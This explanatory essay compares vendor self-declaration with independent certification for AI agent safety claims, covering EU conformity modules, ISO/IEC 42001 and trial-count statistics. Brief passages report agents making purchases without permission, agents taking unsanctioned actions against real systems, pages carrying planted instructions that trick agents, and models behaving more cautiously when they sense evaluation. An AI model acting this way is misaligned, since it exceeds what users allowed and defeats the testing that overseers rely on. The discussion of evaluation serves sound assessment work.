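# AI agent safety claims: when a vendor's self-declaration is enough and when independent certification is needed

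## How product safety claims are vouched for

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions with limited human direction, such as sending messages, spending money, changing files or operating machines. The company that puts an agent on the market, its vendor, usually makes safety claims about it. A safety claim is a statement that an agent, in a named version and use, meets a stated requirement meant to prevent harm, for instance that it will not exceed the spending limit its user sets or pass on the personal data it reads. An organisation considering buying the agent can rely on the vendor's claim, investigate for itself, or ask for an assessment by a body with no interest in the sale.

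Regulators decided long ago which products need independent certification, so shoppers and patients rarely have to make that choice themselves. In the European Union, a kettle manufacturer may vouch for the safety of its own product, but a pacemaker manufacturer must bring in an outside body. Most of this system's vocabulary carries over to AI agents, though some of it fits poorly.

### Who does the checking

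Conformity assessment is the general term for showing whether a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. Kuch and Kirmes's *AI Certification* divides assessors into three groups, following ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines the field's terms. The first party is the vendor, the second party is an organisation that wants to use the product, and the third party is an independent body.

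First-party assessment ends in a self-declaration, the vendor's own signed statement that the product meets the requirements. According to *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, a short guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the vendor may base this statement on confidence in its own quality control, or on tests that it ran or paid others to run. Using an accredited laboratory is optional. Unless the buyer sees the evidence, a declaration backed by six months of laboratory work can be hard to tell from one backed by almost nothing.

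In second-party assessment, the buyer evaluates the product. A bank, for example, might have its security staff attack an agent in a copy of the bank's systems before signing the contract. The bank learns how the agent behaves in the setting that matters to it. But every other buyer has to repeat the work, which a small business such as a dental practice with nine employees won't do.

Independent certification removes that repetition. A certifier, meaning any independent body that assesses and attests, does the work once and issues a written attestation that every buyer can use. The certifier's independence is limited because the vendor normally picks and pays it. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the EU's AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess.

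### What the check consists of

Testing, auditing and certification are different activities in the ISO/IEC 17000 series, although the words mean roughly the same thing in everyday speech. Each activity has its own standard for the people who carry it out. The last column below gives an invented example for an AI agent.

| Activity | What the assessor does | Standard for the assessor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
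| Testing | Measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure | ISO/IEC 17025 | Run 1,000 scripted purchases and count the payments over the limit |
| Inspection | Examines an item against requirements, partly by professional judgement | ISO/IEC 17020 | Review the agent's permissions and the code that enforces the limit |
| Management-system audit and certification | Checks how an organisation runs its processes | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Check that the vendor investigates incidents and approves each release |
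| Product certification | Combines several of these activities, decides, attests and keeps watch afterwards | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certify version 4.2 of the agent for purchases up to €200 |
| Accreditation | Checks that a certifier, laboratory or inspection body is competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 | Confirm that the certifier has staff who can assess agents |

These standards apply to the assessor and do not specify how safe an agent has to be. A laboratory that meets ISO/IEC 17025 has shown that it measures competently. The requirement it measures against has to come from a law, a separate technical standard, or a certification scheme, which is the rulebook for certifying one kind of product.

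A vendor can have its management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The certificate means that an auditor has confirmed the company has working procedures for developing or using AI. The auditor has not certified any agent the company sells, though the certificate is easily mistaken for a product certificate.

Kuch and Kirmes nonetheless think these company-level certificates matter more for AI than for conventional products. A complex model such as a deep neural network is a black box, whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict from its design. There is also no agreed threshold at which a model counts as "robust" or bias in a dataset becomes unacceptable, so a laboratory has little to measure against. However, a company can monitor the conditions in which the model operates and control some of its inputs and outputs, and an auditor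 can check that it does so. Kuch and Kirmes even call such certificates the only "trust anchor" available for black-box systems.

That seems too strong. Buyers can learn a lot by running an agent on their own tasks, even if another laboratory would have designed the test differently. Kuch and Kirmes also work for Germany's national accreditation body, which oversees certifiers. Still, their point about the lack of agreed standards is serious for anyone hoping to buy a certified agent, because two competent certifiers could apply different tests to the same agent and reach opposite verdicts without breaking any rule.

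Accreditation addresses a different worry, that the certifier is incompetent or biased. Jacobs and colleagues describe the European arrangement, in which private bodies assess products and a single national accreditation body in each country, a non-profit public authority, assesses and monitors the private bodies. Before a certifier can carry out the outside assessments that EU product law requires, a member state must also designate it as a notified body. Accreditation is the preferred evidence of the certifier's competence, but a state may evaluate the certifier itself if it shows the other states its documentation.

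A notified body has authority only in the fields for which a state has notified it. A body notified only for machinery, for example, cannot certify protective equipment in that role. The European Union's *Conformity assessment*, a guidance page for manufacturers, warns that some bodies issue "voluntary certificates" in areas beyond their competence. A buyer can learn very little from a certifier's logo on an agent vendor's website without knowing which field the certifier's authority covers.

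### How the EU came to split the work

*The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2016* (2016), an official European Commission manual that has since been updated, traces the EU's present system back to an "Old Approach" in which authorities wrote very detailed technical rules, mostly because they doubted that companies would be rigorous about health and safety. In some fields, such as measuring instruments, public authorities even issued the certificates themselves. Until 1986, European rules of this kind needed unanimous agreement among the member states, which made them very slow to adopt.

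This changed in 1979, when the European Court of Justice ruled on Germany's ban on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur that contained less alcohol than German law required. The court held that goods lawfully sold in one member state should in principle move freely to the others, and that a state could block them only for failing necessary requirements, such as those protecting health. The ruling obliged authorities to admit foreign goods without giving them a reason to trust goods they could not vouch for.

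The Council of Ministers responded on 7 May 1985 with the New Approach. Under it, legislation sets only the essential requirements, preferably as results the product must achieve. The technical detail goes into harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a vendor follows such a standard, its product is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, and in many cases the vendor may then declare conformity itself. The standards are voluntary, but a vendor that uses its own technical solution must prove that the solution satisfies the law. The European Commission notes that this usually means involving an outside body.

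For the kettle, the law requires protection against electric shock and burns, and a harmonised standard turns this into specific temperatures, insulation distances and test methods. The maker runs the tests, keeps a technical file and signs the declaration. The declaration has some credibility because the standard leaves the maker so little discretion. According to the Commission's manual, product liability law also made declarations easier for public authorities to accept. An agent vendor who signs a declaration without a detailed standard to follow is asking for much more trust than the kettle maker does.

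The CE marking on a kettle is the manufacturer's own statement, though many people take it for a seal of official approval. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a manufacturer that affixes the mark declares that the product conforms to all applicable requirements and takes full responsibility for it. This holds even where a notified body has taken part, on the reasoning that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best.

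After the 1985 reform, member states still did not trust each other's products enough, so in 1989 and 1990 the Council added common assessment procedures, known as the Global Approach. By 2008 it was also clear that notified bodies were performing unevenly. The New Legislative Framework, adopted that July, tightened the requirements on them, gave accreditation a legal basis and strengthened market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale and can order them corrected or withdrawn.

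Those checks are the main safeguard against a false declaration, but they are sparse. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024. It also cites a Commission report that calls market surveillance "insufficient".

### The ladder from A to H

The 2008 decision also lists eight assessment procedures, called modules, ranging "from the least to the most stringent". Lawmakers who regulate a type of product choose modules in proportion to the risk, and often let the manufacturer pick from several.

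| Module | What the manufacturer does | What the outside body does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Documents the design, controls production, declares conformity | Nothing |
| B | Submits the technical file and usually a specimen | Examines the design and certifies the type |
| C | Declares that production matches the certified type | Nothing further |
| D | Runs a quality system for production and final testing | Approves and audits that system |
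| E | Runs a quality system for final inspection and testing | Approves and audits that system |
| F | Declares that production matches the certified type | Tests every unit, or a statistical sample |
| G | Submits one individual product with its file | Examines and tests that product |
| H | Runs a quality system for design, production and testing | Approves and audits that system |

The letters are only roughly in order of strictness. Module A, which EU law calls internal control, is the least strict because the manufacturer works alone. Module C also leaves the manufacturer alone during production, but lawmakers must pair it with module B, so an outside body has at least examined the design. Variants of A and C add supervised product checks, for which the manufacturer may use an accredited in-house body, a separate unit of its own organisation. Pairing B with D, E or F extends outside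 scrutiny to production. The strictest are module G, in which a notified body examines the individual product, and H1, a variant of H in which the body examines the design and audits the whole quality system.

Under modules B, F and G the outside body examines products, while under D, E and H it examines the company's quality management system, the documented procedures by which the company designs, tests, changes and monitors what it sells. Jacobs and colleagues point out that B, C, F and G require no audit of that system. This omission matters more for software than for lifts. Modules C to F exist largely because the thousandth unit off a production line may differ from the specimen, whereas copies of a program are identical and differences arise between versions. Under module B the manufacturer must report changes that may affect conformity and get additional approval, which suits a product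 redesigned every few years.

Auditing the company works better when a product gets new versions, but it can miss a bad product. The French maker of the PIP breast implants filled implants with industrial silicone while its quality system had a notified body's approval. The AI Act uses both ends of the range of modules, with one procedure modelled on module A and another that largely mirrors H1.

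American law combines many of the same elements differently. NIST gives the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which has accepted suppliers' declarations for certain digital devices while requiring test results from an accredited laboratory for others. American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and attach a permanent label saying so, whereas in the EU a public authority must approve each type of car before it is sold. The danger of a product therefore does not alone determine whether manufacturers may certify it themselves. That also depends on what happens after a false claim, and American regulators rely heavily on recalls and the courts. NIST notes that a supplier's declaration may be inappropriate where it would compromise health, safety or environmental protection.

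### Why an agent is harder to vouch for than a kettle

A kettle only boils water, so the people who write its safety standard can list nearly everything that might go wrong. An AI agent's user chooses the task at the moment of use, and may choose one that neither the vendor nor the certifier considered. A test can cover a sample of tasks, but nobody knows how well that sample represents the tasks users will set.

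The agent also changes after the sale. Vendors may release new versions every few weeks, while a European standard takes six years on average to produce. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in October to cut this to four years, which would still be far slower than the pace of releases. The wider framework has a similar problem because, as Ashton explains, it concentrates on when a product first goes on the market. The Commission put a revision on its 2026 work programme, and a Council of the EU document calls for a framework that can accommodate later modifications, including to products with a software component.

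Some changes to an agent come from outside the vendor, because many agents run on a model rented from another company, which may update or withdraw the model. A kettle maker also buys parts from other companies, but the thermostat in a kettle stays the same after the kettle is sold. The agent vendor may have to vouch for a component that it cannot inspect or control.

An agent's safety also depends on how it is used. Bench tests of a kettle are informative because it behaves in much the same way in a kitchen. But the same version of an agent can be harmless with read-only access to a calendar and dangerous with a password to the payroll system. The documents and web pages it reads can also change what it does, sometimes because an attacker planted instructions in them. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own work, controls much of this, so a certificate that covers only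 what the vendor shipped omits part of what makes the agent safe or unsafe.

How much each of these difficulties matters depends on the agent. Six invented ones will serve as examples:

- A meeting scheduler reads its user's calendar and email, proposes times and sends invitations.
- A shopping agent compares offers online and pays for purchases with its user's stored card.
- A CV-screening agent reads job applications and ranks the candidates for a recruiter.
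- A medical triage agent asks patients about their symptoms and decides how urgently each of them needs care.
- A water-utility agent operates the controls for pumps, valves and chemical dosing at a public water supplier.
- A coding agent writes and runs software with access to the network, and is built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence.

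## Stating an agent's safety claim so that it can be checked

Suppose the vendor of the shopping agent writes on its website that the agent "is safe". Neither a buyer nor an outside certifier could test this claim, because it doesn't specify which harm or which version of the agent it refers to, or how many failures would be too many. Before anyone can choose between a declaration and a certificate, the vendor has to make a claim that a test could prove false.

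A checkable safety claim has a subject (the agent's version, model, tools and permissions), an intended use, a requirement, a measure, a threshold and an expiry date.

### Rewriting the shopping agent's claim

The requirement comes first because it determines which harm the claim covers. A shopping agent might leak card details, order counterfeits or spend money without permission, and each of these needs its own claim. Unapproved spending is a sensible place to start because it has already happened: OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of several incidents in which an agent judged capable in internal assessments later failed in real use. The vendor's first revision could read, "The agent never charges the user's card unless the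 user has confirmed the item and the full price."

"The shopping agent" is too vague as the subject of a safety claim. The vendor should give the version number, the release of the underlying model, the tools the agent can call and its permissions for using them. An agent that can raise its user's spending limit is a different subject from one that can't, even if the vendor's own code is identical.

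The claim covers private purchases of up to €200 from online shops. It excludes auctions, where the price changes after the user has agreed to it, and company purchasing, where the person who confirms may not be the person who pays.

The vendor has to define what counts as a failure and say who will count them. It could draw tasks at random from recent real use, run them against copies of the shops, and compare every charge in the payment log with the confirmations on record. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of whether it got permission, because the accuracy of that account is part of what needs testing. The scoring rule needs as much care as the tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a fixed rule always scores the same record the same way, so it can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. For example, a script that checks only charges made on the day of purchase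 will miss an unconfirmed charge that arrives a month after the agent signs its user up for a free trial.

The claim also needs a threshold. No finite number of tests can show that an agent will never make an unconfirmed charge, so the vendor has to commit to a rate, such as fewer than 1 unconfirmed charge in 1,000 purchases, at 95% confidence. This is less appealing in marketing than "safe", but a competitor or customer could show it to be false.

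Adding an expiry date gives the finished claim:

> Version 4.2 of the agent runs on the October 2026 release of its model, with a web browser and a payment tool, and has no permission to add cards or raise limits. It charges the card without the user's confirmation of the item and full price in fewer than 1 in 1,000 private purchases of up to €200 from online shops. The vendor measured this at 95% confidence by comparing payment logs with confirmations on randomly drawn tasks. The claim expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or permissions change.

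A precise claim can still be too narrow to be useful. This one does not cover leaked card details, so it does not help a buyer who cares about them. Lawmakers can make the same mistake when they require outside checks. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), an article from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

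### Four kinds of claim and their evidence

Vendors make other claims besides predictions about behaviour, and the evidence for one kind often does little for another.

| Kind of claim | Example from the shopping agent's vendor | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The company follows a process | "We investigate every unconfirmed charge within two days" | Records, staff interviews, a management-system audit |
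| The agent scored X on a test | "Version 4.2 made no unconfirmed charge in 3,000 test purchases" | The tasks, the log of every run, the scoring rule |
| A safeguard exists and works | "The payment service rejects any charge without a code from the user's phone" | Code review, attempts to get round it, tests with it on and off |
| The agent will not do Y | "The agent will not make unconfirmed charges" | Test results, plus reasons to think that the test resembles real use |

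Marketing copy tends to go from a test score on a particular day to a claim that an agent "will not" do something, without giving reasons why the score supports the claim. That claim is a prediction about shops, users and attackers that the tester has never seen.

Safeguard claims are often the best ones available. The payment service in the table is ordinary software outside the AI model, so an engineer can read the code that rejects the charge and check that the agent has no other way to pay. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, recommends running the same tests with a safeguard on and off and comparing how often harm follows. Without that comparison, a vendor may credit a safeguard with preventing harm that would not have occurred even with the safeguard off.

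Vendors also tend to multiply the failure rates of their safeguards, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a confirmation step and a fraud filter each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if the same misleading web page causes both to fail, they could fail together in 1% of cases. *R-BED* uses this higher figure as the upper bound unless there is evidence of independence.

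A vendor that wants to promise that its agent "will not" do something should therefore check whether a safeguard outside the model can enforce the promise. This is often possible for limits on spending, but mostly not for the medical triage agent, because the harm there is a wrong judgement about how urgently a patient needs care, which no such safeguard can reliably detect.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

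An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate supports only the claim that the company follows a process, because the standard lets the company decide how safe its agents have to be.

The ISO (2023) standard requires a company to adopt criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse, and keep records of its work. But the company decides what its management system covers, writes the risk criteria and selects the controls. It may leave out controls on the standard's reference list if it justifies the omission, and its own management accepts whatever risk remains. These requirements set no limit on how often an agent may fail. Two vendors could hold the same certificate even if one tolerates an unconfirmed charge in every 50 purchases and the other tolerates only one in a million.

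ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from ISO (2025), sets additional requirements for the bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It should make the audits more competent and consistent, but they still examine a management system.

Other industries have had to explain the same distinction. *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, a joint notice from ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (an association of accreditation bodies), warns that a food-safety management certificate does not mean that any of a company's products are certified, or that the company will never have to recall one.

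The certificate's scope matters too. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* explain that the cloud company's certificate covers its AI management process for a specified list of services, and that customers are not certified by association. The shopping agent's vendor can't claim the certificate because its agent runs on Amazon's servers, although AWS suggests that the certificate may make it easier for the vendor to get its own.

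Still, the certificate shows a buyer that someone at the vendor is responsible for considering harm. Evidence about the agent itself also requires tests or inspections, such as those in AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the vendor runs 300 test purchases and finds no unconfirmed charge. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 trials, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

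So an agent with no failures in 300 trials could still fail 1% of the time. If customers give it 10,000 tasks a day, it could fail up to 100 times a day. The exact trial counts below come from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and from *R-BED*.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures at 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 a day |
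| 299 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |

These are upper bounds. The agent may be much better than its bound, but the test results can't establish whether it is. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. Kaur calculates that an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still get through 520 trials without a failure 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, too few to support the shopping agent's claim even if every item were relevant to shopping.

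Kaur still sees a use for such tests. A clean run on a few hundred items is good evidence against failures that happen about once in 100 tries. But the tests are inadequate for rarer failures, which are often the ones a certificate is supposed to rule out. A wrong chlorine dose from the water-utility agent might be intolerable even once in 100,000 decisions. Testing for a failure that rare would take about 300,000 independent trials on a realistic copy of a waterworks, which would be a very large project.

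The 3/n shortcut also stops working if any trial fails. With one failure, the vendor needs roughly 4,700 trials to support a bound of 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 if there are none. The vendor has to set its rule for passing before testing starts, because it can't claim 95% confidence if it keeps adding trials until it passes or starts again after each failure.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) words such a result well. It tested whether an evaluation method would accept spurious signals, and the method accepted none in 20 cases. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, compares it with a tolerance of 20% set beforehand, and explicitly declines to claim that the method has no false positives.

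### Why the bound can mislead

The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. Agent tests often violate both assumptions.

The 1% bound assumes that the test purchases are independent. If the agent made 25 of the 300 purchases at each of 12 shops, a quirk in one shop's checkout page can affect 25 results at once. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 purchases provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3.4%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation, but any such clustering makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety.

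A similar problem arises when a test repeats each task. Kaur discusses the published safety results for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 prompts had produced a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, so they need to know what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, but that can't be calculated from the published figures.

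Repeated runs are still necessary, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Scores differed by up to 24.9 percentage points depending on whether a task counted as solved when any of several runs succeeded or only when all of them did. A safety claim needs the stricter count, because wrongly charging a customer's card does harm even if the agent behaves correctly in other runs.

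Better models don't automatically remove this problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide catastrophic failures by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Attackers are a worse problem because they don't pick situations at random. Even if a vendor tests an agent on 300 ordinary product pages without a failure, a fraudster needs to write only one page that tricks it, and can then show that page to every agent that visits. The failure rate on ordinary pages doesn't measure how vulnerable the agent is to pages written to trick it.

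A claim that the coding agent can't carry out a cyberattack should also say how many attempts it covers and whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is tested on a dangerous task with four stages and fails all ten attempts at each stage. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, these results support a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

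Even without attackers, an agent's environment keeps changing. Shops redesign their checkout pages, and tool makers rename the fields their software returns. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on one mix of tasks does not establish any limit on failures in another mix unless there is a reason to link the two.

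Some failures will also be of a kind that nobody has thought to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to bound the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing missed. The calculation uses the number of kinds seen exactly once, because many such kinds suggest that others remain unseen. The paper checks the method in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions from a fixed pool of 4,961. This is a reasonable check of the mathematics, but real users don't draw their tasks from a fixed pool.

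Finally, the model may behave differently under test. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, *Scientific American*, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so testers have lost a way to notice when this happens.

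Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem to be right, which makes it difficult to sign a safety claim before release.

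### What an outside signature adds

An accredited certifier faces nearly all of these problems too. It needs the same 2,995 clean trials to support a rate of 1 in 1,000, it has no sample of next year's attacks, and the model may behave differently when tested. Krywko notes that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, and the European harmonised standards that might help were still incomplete in January 2026. Where no valid test exists, a certifier that signs "the agent will not make unconfirmed charges" is mostly guessing, even if its reputation makes the claim more credible.

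The certifier can do much more to check the vendor's records. It can confirm that 3,000 runs took place, that they used version 4.2 rather than a more cautious build, and that nobody deleted a failed run. It can also read the payment service's code and check whether staff really investigate incidents within two days. Buyers have reason to want these checks, because in nine public safety disclosures for frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

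One might object that this undersells outsiders, who haven't spent a year getting used to the agent, have no launch date to protect, and so find faults that insiders miss. There is some evidence for this. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report that in ten evaluation runs the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

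However, two AI developers published similar accounts in the same month, so insiders can find such things when they look. A structured method helps them. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a detailed catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to assess an emotion-recognition system they had rebuilt themselves. They found that their data covered too few demographic groups to judge fairness, and technical testing then exposed reliability problems that a document review alone could have missed.

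The objection is right about faults, though. If an outside tester gets the agent to make an unconfirmed charge and can reproduce it, the claim that the agent "will not" do so is false, even if the test was unrepresentative. A report that finds no faults is harder to interpret, because the tester may not be very good.

Kaur shows how to weigh a failed attack as evidence that an agent is safe. If a tester's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attack cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of nine. An agent would have to pass about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list to provide the same evidence that it fails once in 2,000 tries rather than once in 1,000. If the tester's attacks succeeded against 85% of acceptable agents instead of 10%, a failed attack would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5. When an expert tries a hundred variations, each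 informed by the last, they count as one trial in this calculation.

These success rates are invented. One way to measure how often a real tester catches unsafe agents is to give it agents with known flaws and count how many it catches. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never publish the detection rate. A buyer who receives a clean report should ask the certifier for its detection rate and how often it flags safe agents as unsafe.

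## How to choose between declaration and certification

Whether certification is worth the fee depends on how much harm the agent could do, as well as on how reliably the certifier detects unsafe agents. If the worst an agent can do is double-book a meeting room, almost any fee is too high, even for a certifier with a good detection rate. A water supplier, whose agent could do far more harm, might sensibly pay for a certifier that misses a third of unsafe agents.

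Regulators of household products have rules of thumb for this choice. CLASP's *Conformity Assessment Supports Compliance at Market Entry*, guidance from an organisation that promotes energy-efficient appliances, recommends a supplier's declaration where products are likely to comply and the authorities have ample resources to check them after sale. It recommends outside testing and certification where the risk of non-compliance is high or those resources are limited. NIST adds that declarations may be unsuitable in places that lack technical infrastructure. In March 2024, World Trade Organization members adopted guidelines to help regulators choose a procedure without creating needless trade barriers, according to the American accreditation body ANAB (2024).

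CLASP's guidance assumes that a laboratory can test the product. That is reasonable for a fridge's electricity consumption, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a medical triage agent is safe. For an AI agent, the choice depends on six questions, the last two of which rarely arise for fridges.

| Question | Answer that favours a declaration | Answer that favours certification |
|---|---|---|
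| How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it? | A refund or correction repairs it | It kills, injures or causes lasting loss |
| Does it fall on people who did not choose the agent? | Only the buyer suffers | Patients, job applicants or residents suffer |
| Would a false claim come to light after sale? | Users soon notice a failure | A failure looks like a normal result |
| Could the vendor pay for the damage? | Its assets or insurance cover the worst case | The damage could bankrupt it |
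| Does a valid test exist? | No, so a certificate would add little | Yes |
| Is a competent certifier available? | No | Yes |

The first four answers show how far anyone can rely on the vendor's word, and the last two show whether a certifier could do better. They can conflict when an agent is dangerous enough to need certification but no valid test exists. The lack of a test doesn't make the vendor's declaration more trustworthy, so the buyer shouldn't rely on either a declaration or a certificate. The buyer can instead cut the agent's permissions, put a safeguard outside the model or have a person approve each action, until the harm it could still do is small enough for a declaration. If none of that is practical, the agent isn't ready for the job.

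### Who suffers the harm, and how badly

Checks after sale and lawsuits work much better for harms that can be reversed, because they start only once something has gone wrong. A shop or bank can refund an unconfirmed €60 charge, but nobody can recall a medical history that an agent has emailed to the wrong person. Checks after sale and lawsuits also cost less than certification when harm is unlikely. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, points out that a liability system has administrative costs only if harm occurs. A certification requirement costs money for every agent, including the harmless ones.

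Severity has to mean the total damage across all users, because small harms add up. If the shopping agent makes 10,000 purchases a day and 1% of them are unconfirmed charges of €60, its users together lose more than €2 million a year. A vendor can easily overlook this total when it deals with complaints one at a time.

Severity also depends on where a product is used. A regulator may accept a declaration for a toaster in a country with sound household wiring, but require laboratory tests for the same toaster where poor wiring has caused serious accidents. How dangerous the coding agent is likewise depends on the access each customer gives it, so a single decision about whether a declaration is enough would be wrong for some customers.

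A buyer who bears the harm can try to protect itself by running its own tests, asking for a lower price or a warranty, or buying something else. People outside the sale can rarely protect themselves. Shavell gives the example of a factory whose pollution does $1,000 of damage that a $100 smoke scrubber would prevent. The victims could in principle pay the factory to install the scrubber, but they may be too numerous to organise, or may not know that they are at risk.

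A buyer's satisfaction is poor evidence for a safety claim that protects someone else. When a recruiter uses a CV-screening agent, for example, job applicants don't see the contract, and most never learn which software ranked them. The recruiter may be happy with an agent that saves ten hours a week, without noticing that it marks down anyone with a gap in their employment.

### Whether a false claim would come to light

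In economics, credence qualities are those that buyers can't judge even after use (Darby and Karni, 1973, *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*). One of Darby and Karni's examples is the removal of an appendix, which is worthwhile only if the organ is diseased, and the patient has to take the surgeon's word for that. Credence qualities added a category to the economist Phillip Nelson's earlier division of goods (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*). Shoppers can judge clothes before they buy them and wine once they drink it, but they may never find out whether a mechanic replaced a part that still worked.

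The same agent can have some qualities that users can judge from experience and others that they may not be able to. The meeting scheduler's user finds out about a double booking within days, when two people turn up at once. If the scheduler also copies the user's contacts to a server abroad, the user may never know. Triage errors are even harder to detect, because a patient whom the agent wrongly told to stay at home may recover by luck. When the CV-screening agent rejects good applicants, the recruiter never sees how they would have performed.

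Reviews and competition might seem to solve this problem by driving out bad vendors. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested that hope in an experiment with 936 participants. Each buyer needed either a high-quality or a low-quality service, and only the seller knew which. The researchers switched four conditions on and off:

- liability, under which sellers had to provide a service good enough for the buyer's need;
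- verifiability, under which sellers could charge only for the quality they had provided;
- reputation, under which buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before;
- competition, under which buyers could choose between several sellers.

Theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference, while verifiability and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided services too poor to meet the buyer's need.

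This is a reason to doubt that customer ratings can keep vendors honest about an agent's hidden qualities. But the participants knew only how a seller had treated them, so public incident reports might work better. The experiment also made liability look easier to enforce than it is, because its rules prevented sellers in the liability condition from providing inadequate service. A real vendor can do so, and the victim then has to notice, find a lawyer and win the case.

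### When the threat of punishment is enough

How reliable a self-declaration is depends heavily on what happens to a vendor who signs a false one. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared making parties pay for harm after it happens with imposing safety rules in advance. He identified four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they would be sued, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that it is fairly sensible for societies to leave typical accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

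For a single vendor, the condition is simple. A declaration is credible when

**chance of detection × penalty > gain from a false claim.**

The penalty for a false declaration includes fines, damages and lost business. Suppose a vendor would gain €300,000 by skipping its tests and declaring the agent safe. To outweigh that gain on average, the penalty would have to exceed €600,000 if the vendor had a 50% chance of getting caught, and €6 million if the chance were 5%.

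The chance of detection is often lower than it first appears, because someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the agent and prove that the vendor's statement was false. If people notice half of all failures, trace 40% of those to the agent and prove the statement false in half of the traced cases, the vendor gets caught 10% of the time. Good logs make it easier to trace the harm and prove the statement false. They do much less to help people notice the harm, which is why credence qualities are such a problem for declarations.

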